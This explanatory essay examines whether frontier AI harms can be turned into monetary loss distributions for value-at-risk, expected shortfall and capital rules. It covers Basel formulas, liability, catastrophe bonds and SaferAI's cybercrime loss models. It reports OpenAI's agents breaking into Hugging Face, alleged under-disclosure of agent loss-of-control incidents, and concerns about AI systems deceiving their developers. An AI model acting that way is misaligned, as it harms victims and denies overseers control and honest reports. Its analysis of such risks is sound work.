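# Whether AI harms can be expressed as monetary loss distributions for risk measurement

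## What value-at-risk, expected shortfall and risk weights require of a loss

Banks and insurers in most of the world must hold a minimum amount of their own funds against possible large losses. Supervisors base this minimum, called the capital requirement, on an estimate of how much an institution could lose over a set period and how probable losses of each size are. Most of the calculation uses value-at-risk, expected shortfall and risk weights, all of which take losses in money as their input.

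Some authors and officials now want to supervise the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) along similar lines. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, compares current frontier AI governance to bank regulation before the 2008 crisis and the reforms that followed it, such as the international Basel III rules, and proposes a two-layer early warning and response system. According to Lawfare, Bloomberg reported in 2026 that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a frontier AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American securities brokers.

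The harms that worry people about frontier AI include mass deaths, damage to public knowledge and AI systems that nobody can correct, none of which comes with a dollar value. A scheme that kept money as its unit would have to assign them one, and whether anyone can do that depends on what the bank formulas need as input.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

A loss distribution is a list of the possible losses over a fixed period, usually a year, with a probability for each. Write L for the loss. Value-at-risk (VaR) at a confidence level α, such as 99%, is the loss that L does not exceed with probability α:

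VaR(α) = the smallest ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α

Expected shortfall (ES) at the same level is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases, so at 99% it is the average over the worst 1%. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, who applies both measures to AI, writes ES as an average of all the VaRs above the chosen level:

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

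Value-at-risk and expected shortfall can behave differently. Suppose a firm faces 1,000 equally likely outcomes next year. It loses $10 million in 989 of them, $1 billion in 10, and $1 trillion in one.

For the 99% VaR, look for the smallest loss that at least 990 of the 1,000 years do not exceed. Ten million dollars falls just short, since only 989 years stay within it. One billion dollars covers 999 years, so the 99% VaR is $1 billion. The worst 1% is the worst ten years, which means the trillion-dollar year and nine of the billion-dollar years:

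ES(99%) = (1 × $1,000 billion + 9 × $1 billion) / 10 = $100.9 billion

(The exact definition matters when a distribution is this lumpy. Someone who averaged only the years strictly worse than the VaR would get $1 trillion, because there is only one such year.)

If the loss in the worst year were ten times larger, at $10 trillion, the 99% VaR would still be $1 billion, but the ES would rise to about $1 trillion. VaR is a threshold, so it doesn't change when the losses above it grow. This is the usual criticism of VaR, and Perrier repeats it. The same insensitivity makes VaR easier to compute. An analyst who knows that a catastrophe has a probability well under 1% can calculate a 99% VaR without any idea of how large the catastrophe would be, but needs that size to calculate ES.

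### How a risk weight becomes required capital

Each bank loan has a risk weight. The bank multiplies the size of the loan by this weight to get the amount on which it computes its required capital. Under the 8% minimum ratio, a €100 million loan with a weight of 100% requires €8 million of capital, and the same loan with a weight of 50% requires €4 million.

The risk weights are based on a loss distribution, which the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) divides into expected and unexpected loss. Expected loss is the average, which a bank can forecast and should cover out of interest and provisions. For a single loan, it is the probability of default (PD) times the exposure at default (EAD) times the share of the exposure that the bank will not recover, the loss given default (LGD). Unexpected loss is the difference between that average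 and the VaR, and capital exists to absorb it. The rules deliberately require no capital for losses beyond the VaR. A bank could conceivably lose its entire loan book in one year, but the Committee considers that so unlikely that holding capital against it would be inefficient.

The note gives the capital requirement K, as a fraction of the exposure, for a loan to a company. In two steps, the calculation is:

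bad-year PD = N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) )

K = LGD × (bad-year PD − PD) × maturity adjustment

N is the cumulative normal distribution, G is its inverse, and R measures how closely the borrower's finances follow the economy. The formula estimates how likely the borrower is to default in a year so bad for the economy that it occurs once in a thousand years. Take a €100 million loan with a PD of 1%, an LGD of 45% and a maturity of two and a half years. The Committee's correlation function gives an R of about 19%, and in the 1-in-1,000 year the default probability rises from 1% to 14%. Multiplying by the LGD gives a loss of 6.31% of the loan. Subtracting the expected loss of 0.45% leaves 5.86%, and multiplying by the maturity adjustment of 1.26 gives a K of 7.39%.

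Risk-weighted assets are then 12.5 × K × EAD, or €92.3 million, so the risk weight is about 92%. Because 12.5 is the reciprocal of 8%, 8% of risk-weighted assets equals K × EAD, or €7.39 million of capital.

For the invented 1,000 years, the same subtraction of expected loss from VaR gives a slightly negative number, because the 99% VaR is $1 billion and the average loss is about $1.02 billion, nearly all of it from the single trillion-dollar year. A rule that sets capital by this difference would require none. This does not happen with ordinary loans, whose average loss lies far below the tail. It can happen when one rare outcome accounts for most of the average loss, as it does for several of the AI harms that people fear most.

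Supervisors also wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, not on what else the bank holds, so that banks could add up capital across loans. The Committee's loan formula therefore assumes a portfolio of very many small exposures, in which losses specific to individual borrowers cancel out and only the state of the economy matters. The Committee estimated the formula's correlations from supervisors' records of past defaults. A developer whose risk comes from two or three widely used models lacks both such a portfolio and such records.

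### Levels and horizons in force

Basel II asked banks to measure the risk of trading losses by a 99% VaR over ten days. Danielsson (2025) recounts in *Risk Regulations* that banks failed in 2008 although they appeared to be doing well by their VaR. The Swiss bank UBS lost $19 billion on securities made from American subprime mortgages. According to Danielsson, its risk managers had picked models that would not register subprime risk, so dishonesty was partly to blame. The Basel Committee responded by switching to ES.

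The Basel Committee's current standard, *Internal models approach*, requires banks to compute a 97.5% ES over ten days and scale it up for positions that take longer to sell, to as much as 120 days. Banks must also calibrate it to the worst twelve months for their portfolio in a record going back at least to 2007. A separate charge for defaults among traded positions uses a 99.9% VaR over one year. The standard for loans also uses a 99.9% confidence level over one year, which the Committee describes, in a note it still lists as current, as losses exceeding capital "on average once in a thousand years".

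European insurers use a lower confidence level. Article 101 of the EU's Solvency II directive, as published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, sets their requirement at the one-year 99.5% VaR of the insurer's own funds. Losses should exceed that amount once in two hundred years.

| What the rule covers | Measure | Confidence level | Period | Result at that level for the invented distribution |
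|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' trading losses | ES | 97.5% | 10 days, scaled up to 120 | $40.4 billion |
| Defaults in the trading book | VaR | 99.9% | 1 year | $1 billion |
| Banks' loans | VaR, less expected loss | 99.9% | 1 year | $1 billion before the subtraction |
| EU insurers | VaR | 99.5% | 1 year | $1 billion |

The last column applies each confidence level to the 1,000 years above and ignores the difference in periods. Every VaR in it is $1 billion, whether or not one of those years has a trillion-dollar loss.

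The bank figures are the international standard, but they are not law everywhere. The Basel Committee has no formal powers, as Danielsson points out, and leaves member countries to implement its standards. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes the result across the EU, UK and US as fragmented. A nominal 99.9% also does not guarantee that level of safety. The paper *99.9%* estimates that under Basel II an average-quality bank's loss-absorbing capital was sufficient with a probability of only 95% to 99%, which could mean a failure as often as once in twenty years. This was because only a quarter to a half of the required capital had to be of a kind that absorbs losses.

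### Coherence

What should any sensible measure of risk do? Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath gave the standard answer in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). They call a measure coherent if it meets four conditions, which in terms of losses come to this:

- Monotonicity: if one position loses at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its measured risk is at least as high.
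- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss of c raises the measured risk by exactly c, and setting aside c in cash lowers it by c.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling the position doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two positions together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

ES meets all four. VaR meets the first three but can violate subadditivity. Suppose a developer sells two products, and each has an independent 0.7% chance of causing a $1 billion loss in a year and otherwise causes none. Each product alone has a 99% VaR of zero, because the chance of no loss is 99.3%. The chance that at least one causes a loss is about 1.4%, so the 99% VaR of the two together is $1 billion, which exceeds the sum of their separate VaRs. The 99% ES is $0.7 billion for each product and about $1.005 billion for the pair, which is less than the $1.4 billion sum.

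This matters for AI because the worrying harms are rare and come in many kinds. If each kind has less than a 1% chance of occurring, the 99% VaR for each is zero, even if the developer has a substantial chance of causing at least one disaster. ES would count these harms, but it depends on the size of the worst losses, which nobody knows.

Under translation invariance, a dollar of cash cancels a dollar of loss, so the loss and the capital must be in the same unit.

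### The properties a loss must have

The loss first needs a single unit. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the current standard for loans, has banks state their exposures in currency. By contrast, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety guide, which defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm to people. That definition does not require severity to be a sum of money, or even a number, so a developer could follow it and still have nothing to put into a VaR formula.

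It must also be possible to add losses together. Unless a $3 billion loss from fraud and a $2 billion loss from an outage in the same year make a $5 billion loss, there is no total whose distribution can be measured. The capital required for each loss need not add in the same way, because bad outcomes may not coincide. Under Solvency II, as Better Regulation reproduces the rules, insurers compute a 99.5% VaR for each type of risk and then combine the results with correlation coefficients. The Basel Committee is more cautious about trading losses. It gives half the weight to the bank-wide ES and half to the sum of separate figures for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. Both procedures assume that the parts are already in the same currency. Correlation coefficients measure how far two losses tend to occur together and cannot convert one kind of loss into another.

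Each outcome needs a probability, and small errors in the tail can change the result greatly. If two of the 1,000 invented years cost $1 trillion instead of one, with one fewer of the $10 million years, the 99.9% VaR rises from $1 billion to $1 trillion. An error of one chance in a thousand is small by the standards of AI forecasting. The list of outcomes must also be complete, at least in the tail. In EU law, Article 101 covers "all quantifiable risks", so the resulting figure leaves out any risk that insurers cannot quantify. The operational risks that insurers must count also exclude damage to reputation and risks from strategic decisions.

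When a bank lacks the data to model a source of trading loss, the Basel Committee requires it to use a stress scenario at least as prudent as the expected shortfall. If the bank cannot produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss. This is harsh but workable for a bondholder, who cannot lose more than the bond's value. The only such limit on the harm from an AI system is the loss of everyone and everything.

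ES requires the average loss in the tail to be finite. VaR is a threshold, so it exists however large the losses beyond it become. In some fat-tailed distributions, the probability of extreme losses falls so slowly that the average is infinite, and a capital requirement based on ES would then be infinite too.

Finally, there has to be a way to check the estimate. Daily trading losses should exceed a sound 99% VaR on two or three of 250 trading days, so supervisors count how often they do, and too many exceedances raise a multiplier on the bank's capital from 1.5 to as much as 2. At 99.9% over one year, the Committee rules out robust direct validation by standard backtesting and relies instead on stress tests, sensitivity analyses and scenarios. Banks can build those from decades of defaults. Perrier attempts the equivalent for AI in a logistics chain of demand forecasting, warehouse picking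 and delivery, but has to borrow distributions from similar non-AI processes because data on AI losses are so scarce.

A distribution of AI harms could fail on any of these points, and different harms will probably fail on different ones. AI-assisted cybercrime looks most like an ordinary insured loss, because its victims already pay for it in money. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists the malicious development or deployment of biological weapons among the risks of frontier systems, alongside large-scale cyberattacks. When misuse kills many people, the primary loss is lives, and someone would have to choose a price for them. Epistemic damage is harm to a society's ability to find out what is true and to agree on it. Ziosi and colleagues mention one route to it, wider access to tools for making deceptive content, but it is hard to say even what one would count. Loss of control is a situation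 in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The Carnegie Endowment's concerns about systems that operate with unprecedented autonomy and deceive their own developers belong here. In the most extreme case, nobody would be left alive to compensate.

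## Whose loss is counted: the developer's own costs or the harm to others

A bank's VaR measures what the bank itself may lose and leaves out the losses of depositors, borrowers and the wider economy. This omission matters less than one might expect, because much of the harm banks do to others comes from running out of money, and capital that keeps a bank solvent also protects the people who depend on it.

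An AI developer can stay solvent, and even profitable, while its systems harm people who have never dealt with it. Its own costs, such as fines, court judgments and lost business, are already in money, so an analyst can compute a value at risk (VaR) for them without converting anything. Third-party harm, which falls on people other than the developer and its customers, counts toward that VaR only when somebody makes the developer pay for it.

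### A value-at-risk for an AI system

Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, works through a calculation of this kind for a firm that uses AI. In his scenario, criminals tamper with the confidential data behind an AI system that ranks people, so that it favours men over women. He estimates the firm's loss with FAIR, a method from information security that combines how often attacks succeed with what each success costs. Each input is a range:

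| Input | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks per year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Capability of the attackers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Resistance of the defences | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Lost productivity per successful attack | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance that a fine or judgment follows | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Size of the fine or judgment | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |

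An attack succeeds when the attackers' capability exceeds the resistance of the defences, which happens nearly every time under these ranges. Enríquez then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input, calculates the year's loss, and repeats this 1,000 times. The average annual loss is $55,884, with one year in ten below $30,743 and one in ten above $87,879.

The average is easy to check by hand. Enríquez mentions the PERT formula, (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6, as a simpler alternative to simulation. It gives 5.17 attacks a year, $4,167 of lost productivity for each, and an 80% chance of a fine or judgment averaging $8,333:

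5.17 × ($4,167 + 0.8 × $8,333) ≈ $56,000

Fines and judgments make up about three-fifths of the firm's estimated loss, so most of that estimate is a forecast of how regulators and courts will behave.

To get a VaR from the simulation, Enríquez discards every result below the 10th percentile and above the 90th, because he considers the distribution unstable near its ends. He then takes the 95th percentile of the remaining results, which is $81,589. This is lower than the 90th percentile of the full simulation, $87,879, because the cut removed the tail. The 95th percentile of the middle 80% of results is only the 86th percentile of the original distribution (10 + 0.95 × 80), so losses will exceed his VaR about one year in seven, rather than the one year in twenty that a 95% VaR implies.

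Here the cut makes a difference of thousands of dollars. On the previous section's invented distribution of 1,000 equally likely years, the cut would remove the worst hundred years, including all ten years that cost $1 billion and the one that cost $1 trillion. Every remaining year costs $10 million, so the VaR and the ES would both be $10 million at any confidence level.

The harm to women whom the tampered system ranks too low affects the result only through the fines. Enríquez wants firms to assess the risk to people's rights alongside their own legal risk. But he finds the material impact on people hard to measure, so he proposes predicting what the authorities will fine, reasoning that they will eventually have to estimate that impact. This works only to the extent that fines reflect the harm. Suppose the system ranks job applicants, and one attack pushes ten women into jobs that pay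 $10,000 a year less. Together they lose $100,000 in the first year alone, but the inputs include at most $14,000 for a fine or judgment.

### How liability turns harm into a developer's loss

If courts made developers pay for all the harm they caused, a developer's own losses would include everyone else's, and it wouldn't matter whose loss the VaR measured. Actual liability falls well short of this. Write H for the harm to others in money, c for the share of it that courts compensate, q for the probability that victims can prove the developer responsible, and W for the most that the developer can pay. Its expected payment is

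q × min(cH, W)

where min means the smaller of the two amounts. Take some invented figures: $1 trillion of harm, half of it compensable, a one-in-five chance of proof, and a developer that can pay $100 billion. The developer expects to pay $20 billion, or 2% of the harm. If the harm doubled, it would still expect to pay $20 billion.

The compensable share, c, is low for harms spread across a whole society, because a claimant usually needs a loss of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) later sued OpenAI. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST claims the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It is hard to see who could show a loss like that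 when AI-generated falsehoods make everybody a little worse informed.

Even a person with an obvious loss has to prove who caused it. California's AB 316 removes one obstacle by barring companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm on its own. Victims still have to connect the harm to a particular developer's system, and an attacker who used a chatbot may also have used a search engine, a rival chatbot and their own knowledge. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. The province may well have to show that a report would have changed what happened.

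Some victims may not know that there is anyone to sue. A later lawsuit by California claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has notified the organisations affected.

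### Damages larger than the firm

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages it owes. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that a sufficiently large catastrophe would make every AI firm judgment-proof. He cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Victims go uncompensated for whatever the firm cannot pay. The firm has no financial reason to guard against harm beyond what it can pay, because its own loss stops growing there.

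A developer cannot lose more than it has, so the expected shortfall of its own losses is finite even when the average harm to others is infinite. A supervisor who saw only the developer's figure would not learn how heavy the tail of that harm is.

Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe that it could not pay for, all the other frontier developers would have to cover the excess. He models this on the state guaranty associations that step in when an American insurer becomes insolvent. Riskier firms would owe more, and a regulator could approximate each firm's risk from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Every firm would also have a reason to watch its rivals.

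Shared liability would change a capital calculation quite a lot. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 0.3% chance per year of causing a catastrophe it cannot pay for, and nothing else goes wrong. If each firm is liable only for its own catastrophes, its 99% VaR is zero because its chance of a loss is below 1%. Under shared liability, a catastrophe at any of the five costs all of them money. The chance of at least one is about 1.5% per year, so every firm has a positive 99% VaR.

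One worry is moral hazard, where firms take more risk because others will bear part of the cost. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make rival firms pay only after the responsible firm has run out of money. He is not sure this is best for AI, because the failing firm might be close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous buyer. Rivals could instead start paying once the liability passes a fixed sum, and the responsible firm could repay them over time. He also argues that firms' limited assets already create moral hazard at the public's expense, and that shifting the cost to rivals would give them a reason to object to the risks.

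The scheme raises W in the formula and leaves c and q unchanged. With the invented figures above, unlimited funds would raise the expected payment from $20 billion to $100 billion, a tenth of the harm. Friedman accepts that the scheme depends on q, since the threat of having to pay for a rival has little effect if courts rarely find firms liable. The pooled funds are also limited, and a catastrophe would probably shrink them by cutting the value of every AI company at once.

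### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

Developers could also pay someone else to take the risk, which would give it a market price. Conventional insurers may be able to cover harms such as copyright infringement, according to *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. Extreme AI risks are harder to insure because insurers set premiums from a stable record of past damages, which AI does not have, and because a single catastrophe could exceed any one insurer's capital and strain the reinsurers that cover insurers' losses.

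The commentators propose catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bond and hold the investors' money as collateral. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, at a higher rate if an independent index rated its safety practices as poor. If a catastrophe met the bond's trigger conditions, the investors would lose some or all of the collateral, which would go towards the damage.

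Much depends on what triggers the bond's payout. Court-awarded damages would be an accurate trigger but a slow one, and would bring back all the problems with c and q. Using total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments over which company was responsible, but would give each company less reason to be careful. A measurable event, such as an AI system autonomously gaining access to resources above some threshold, could trigger a quick payout of a sum agreed in advance, with no need to value the harm. However, it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. AI Frontiers' commentators suggest a combination in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it.

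They assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a further four to six times that amount for taking such a poorly understood risk, which would make the coupon 10% to 14% of the collateral. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most 0.4% of the damage from Katrina. The commentators think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still be at most 4% of that damage.

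A supervisor could not learn much about the probability of a catastrophe from the coupon either. By the commentators' formula, a 12% coupon fits an expected loss of 2% with a multiple of five, or an expected loss of 4% with a multiple of two. Both multiples are within the range they report for past catastrophe bonds. Investors also cannot lose more than the collateral, so they have no reason to care how far the damage exceeds it. A supervisor therefore could not use the price to estimate an ES for the harm itself.

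### Who paid for the Hugging Face breach

The direct victims of the July 2026 breach were Hugging Face and some of its customers. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, and said its other models, applications and software packages were unaffected. Hugging Face presumably also had to pay for investigation and repair. As of mid-November 2026, neither company appears to have published an estimate of the breach's cost, and there is no public sign of a settlement or of a damages claim by Hugging Face.

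Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing capacity and a full record of the agents' activity. OpenAI had agreed to neither when *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported the request on 27 July. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), the chief executive wanted the computing capacity instead of a lawsuit. The $100 million is the one large figure in the case, but it is an opening demand in a negotiation, not a measured loss.

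LASST's suit against OpenAI has no loss figure because the group seeks no damages. It wants a court order barring OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation. LASST argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions, meaning that it leaves other people to bear them (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face is not a party, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

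On 16 November, California also sued, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), published by the California Attorney General's Office, Attorney General Rob Bonta objects to the public having to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. That cost is also a third-party loss, probably spread across many people, but the remedies he seeks do not measure it. He wants court orders, the return of money gained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

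The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counted violations, even though the breach and the harm to Hugging Face would be the same. International Business Times UK lists two named defendants. Each would owe $200,000 if the court found one violation for each of about 80 incidents, or $1.75 million if it found one for each of the roughly 700 agents that allegedly took part in the attack. California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and the total could be far higher if the court counted every person misled.

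No court has ruled on the claims. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If he is right about the other labs, an analyst building a loss distribution for frontier AI will have more incidents to include. For this incident, the only sums available are a negotiating demand and a statutory penalty.

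## Harms that already have a price: AI-assisted cybercrime

Cybercrime losses are easier to express in money than most of the harms people fear from frontier AI. Criminals steal funds or demand ransoms, and victims also pay for repairs and lose business while their systems are down. Banks already hold capital against such losses, which the Basel III rules count as operational risk, according to *A Bonus-Malus Framework for Cyber Risk Insurance and Optimal Cybersecurity Provisioning* (2021). If analysts cannot build a usable loss distribution for cybercrime, they will struggle to build one for other AI harms.

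In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published an attempt to estimate losses from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes six steps for getting from an AI system's abilities to an annual loss, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies them to cybercrime. There is little comparable work. Ziosi and colleagues found only limited research on risk measures for frontier AI, including an earlier SaferAI paper.

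### From attackers and attempts to an annual loss

Murray and colleagues first chose which attacks to model. A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack, and the example lists in the methodology allow 560 combinations. They kept nine that are common, realistic and likely to change if criminals use AI. These range from phishing by amateurs, who send messages that trick people into handing over money or access, to espionage by states.

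This selection favours attacks that have happened before. Murray and colleagues acknowledged the bias but thought it acceptable over twelve months, because they expected new kinds of attack to remain a small part of the risk in that time. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no human criminal involved, an attack that fits none of the nine scenarios.

Each scenario then becomes a product of four numbers:

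annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success breaks down further into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. An attacker has to succeed at every step, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose 100 criminal groups each try 20 attacks a year, each attack has five steps that each succeed 60% of the time, and a successful attack costs the victim $1 million. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, and the expected annual loss is about $156 million. If AI raised the success rate of every step to 70%, an attempt would succeed 16.8% of the time and the expected loss would be about $336 million, with the same number of groups and attempts.

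The third step is to estimate a baseline, the values all these numbers would have if criminals got no useful help from AI. SaferAI based it on incident reports, police and industry statistics, and past cases, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. To test whether reviews catch mistakes, the researchers once falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. That is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer. The underlying data are also poor, since attackers publish little and victims often hide attacks.

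SaferAI represented AI capability with two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that an AI system must find, exploit or repair. SaferAI chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, it asked experts to estimate every factor in the risk model, assuming criminals had an AI system that could do that task and all the easier ones. With a table of these estimates, SaferAI can convert a new AI model's benchmark score into a loss without asking the experts again.

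Such a table covers only the scores its makers anticipated, and AI systems' Cybench scores have risen quickly. SaferAI's calculation for the best AI of the time used a model that solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) had rejected Cybench as an indicator because the best score was already about 93%. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI system deceives people, although phishing depends on that.

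SaferAI ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, in which software locks a firm's data until the firm pays. This scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, each with a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lay within that range. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

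The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation like Enríquez's, except that each run draws all its values from one randomly chosen expert's ranges. The result is a distribution of annual losses in dollars.

### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected annual loss was higher with the best AI available in late 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing. The estimators attributed this to AI's skill at writing personalised messages and collecting information about targets. Neither benchmark measures these skills, so the largest effect in the study has the weakest connection to the test scores it is supposed to be based on.

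Losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts thought current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. Part of the fall was probably an artefact of their ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. Such ranges can lower the mean even when the most likely value goes up. In an invented baseline, the damage per attack is at least $1 million, most likely $2 million and at most $15 million. With the PERT formula from the previous section, which SaferAI also uses for quantities, the mean is (1 + 4 × 2 + 15) / 6 = $4 million. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely damage to $2.5 million, but gives a range of only $1 million to $4 million, the mean falls to $2.5 million.

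On the ransomware scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. These errors compound because the quantities are multiplied together, so three quantities that are each 70% too low give a loss that is 97% too low. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total loss could differ by more than a factor of ten.

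The human experts also disagreed, more about quantities than about probabilities. One of them apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure a third of its size for a factor that AI was supposed to increase. In the human results, the mean loss was above the 75th percentile, so a few very high estimates largely determined the average. The spread also grew with AI capability in almost all of the nine scenarios.

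Murray and colleagues currently recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions. They hope that publishing numbers will let experts see where they disagree, which phrases like "significant risk" do not. That is a reasonable purpose, but setting a capital requirement is a different one because it requires an exact number.

### A distribution of averages

SaferAI's output would not be a VaR even if the estimates were exact, because VaR depends on how much losses vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues explain that all the randomness in SaferAI's simulation comes from the experts' uncertainty about the factors, so the simulation produces a distribution of possible values for the average annual loss.

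Suppose everyone agrees that a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The average annual loss is $1 billion. Because nobody is uncertain about that average, the simulation returns $1 billion every time, and every percentile of its output is $1 billion. But the real 99% VaR is zero, and the real 99.9% VaR is $100 billion.

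This matters less for common crimes such as phishing, because thousands of small, independent attacks average out and the loss in any one year will probably be close to the mean. It matters a great deal for rare, very large attacks, which are the ones capital requirements exist for. SaferAI also fits every factor with a distribution that has a fixed maximum, so the simulated loss can never exceed a limit implied by the experts' ranges. Murray and colleagues say the method probably underestimates risk when losses have fat tails, and suggest modelling the tail separately.

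*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, models the risk from worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which damaged data on computers around the world in 2017. It splits the risk into attackers' abilities, their willingness and the resulting damage, and draws on past cases and a pilot survey of experts and forecasters. Other large attacks have no past case of the right size. One of the reports listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* considers a catastrophic attack on the American power grid, which would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

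According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the International Monetary Fund reported in 2024 that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled since 2017. A loss distribution fitted only to the older years would have underestimated later extreme losses.

The nine scenarios also don't add up to a total loss, and a VaR needs the distribution of that total. Murray and colleagues would have liked one number to compare with a risk limit, but they found that scenarios had to be very detailed before anyone could estimate them, so they gave up breadth.

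### What cybercrime costs in a year

Another way to estimate the total is to start with losses from all cybercrime worldwide and work out how much AI adds to them. Estimates of those worldwide losses differ by a factor of more than 600.

The lowest estimate of cybercrime losses comes from complaints to the FBI. In 2024, victims reported losses of $16.6 billion in 859,532 complaints, or about $19,000 each. The highest figures come from Cybersecurity Ventures, a research firm, which projected costs of $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The Open University's *Global Cybercrime Damage Costs* repeats the same firm's figure of $684.9 million an hour, or about $6 trillion a year, which is presumably from an earlier projection. In a forum post, *is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, a sceptical writer could not find out how anyone had computed the trillions,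 and noted that the software industry is worth only about $1 trillion a year, so cybercrime would have to cost several times what the industry produces.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a GovAI report without formal peer review, estimates that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The report surveys 27 earlier estimates, then combines three independent sources: a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, both scaled up to the world, and global spending on cybersecurity. Of the figures here, this one has the most traceable method, though its interval spans a factor of ten.

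That range is wide compared with the changes regulators might care about. In March 2026 Lukosiute and colleagues added a calculation of how much AI would have to increase cybercrime to cause $1 billion or $10 billion of extra damage. On a base of $500 billion, these are increases of 0.2% and 2%. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* mentions a 10% increase as one possible threshold, which would be $50 billion a year.

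### One kind of attack, worked through

Anterola and colleagues use the $500 billion as the starting point for a calculation of what a single AI model adds. They want thresholds that different companies could share, and they take expected harm as the common measure. For each kind of attack:

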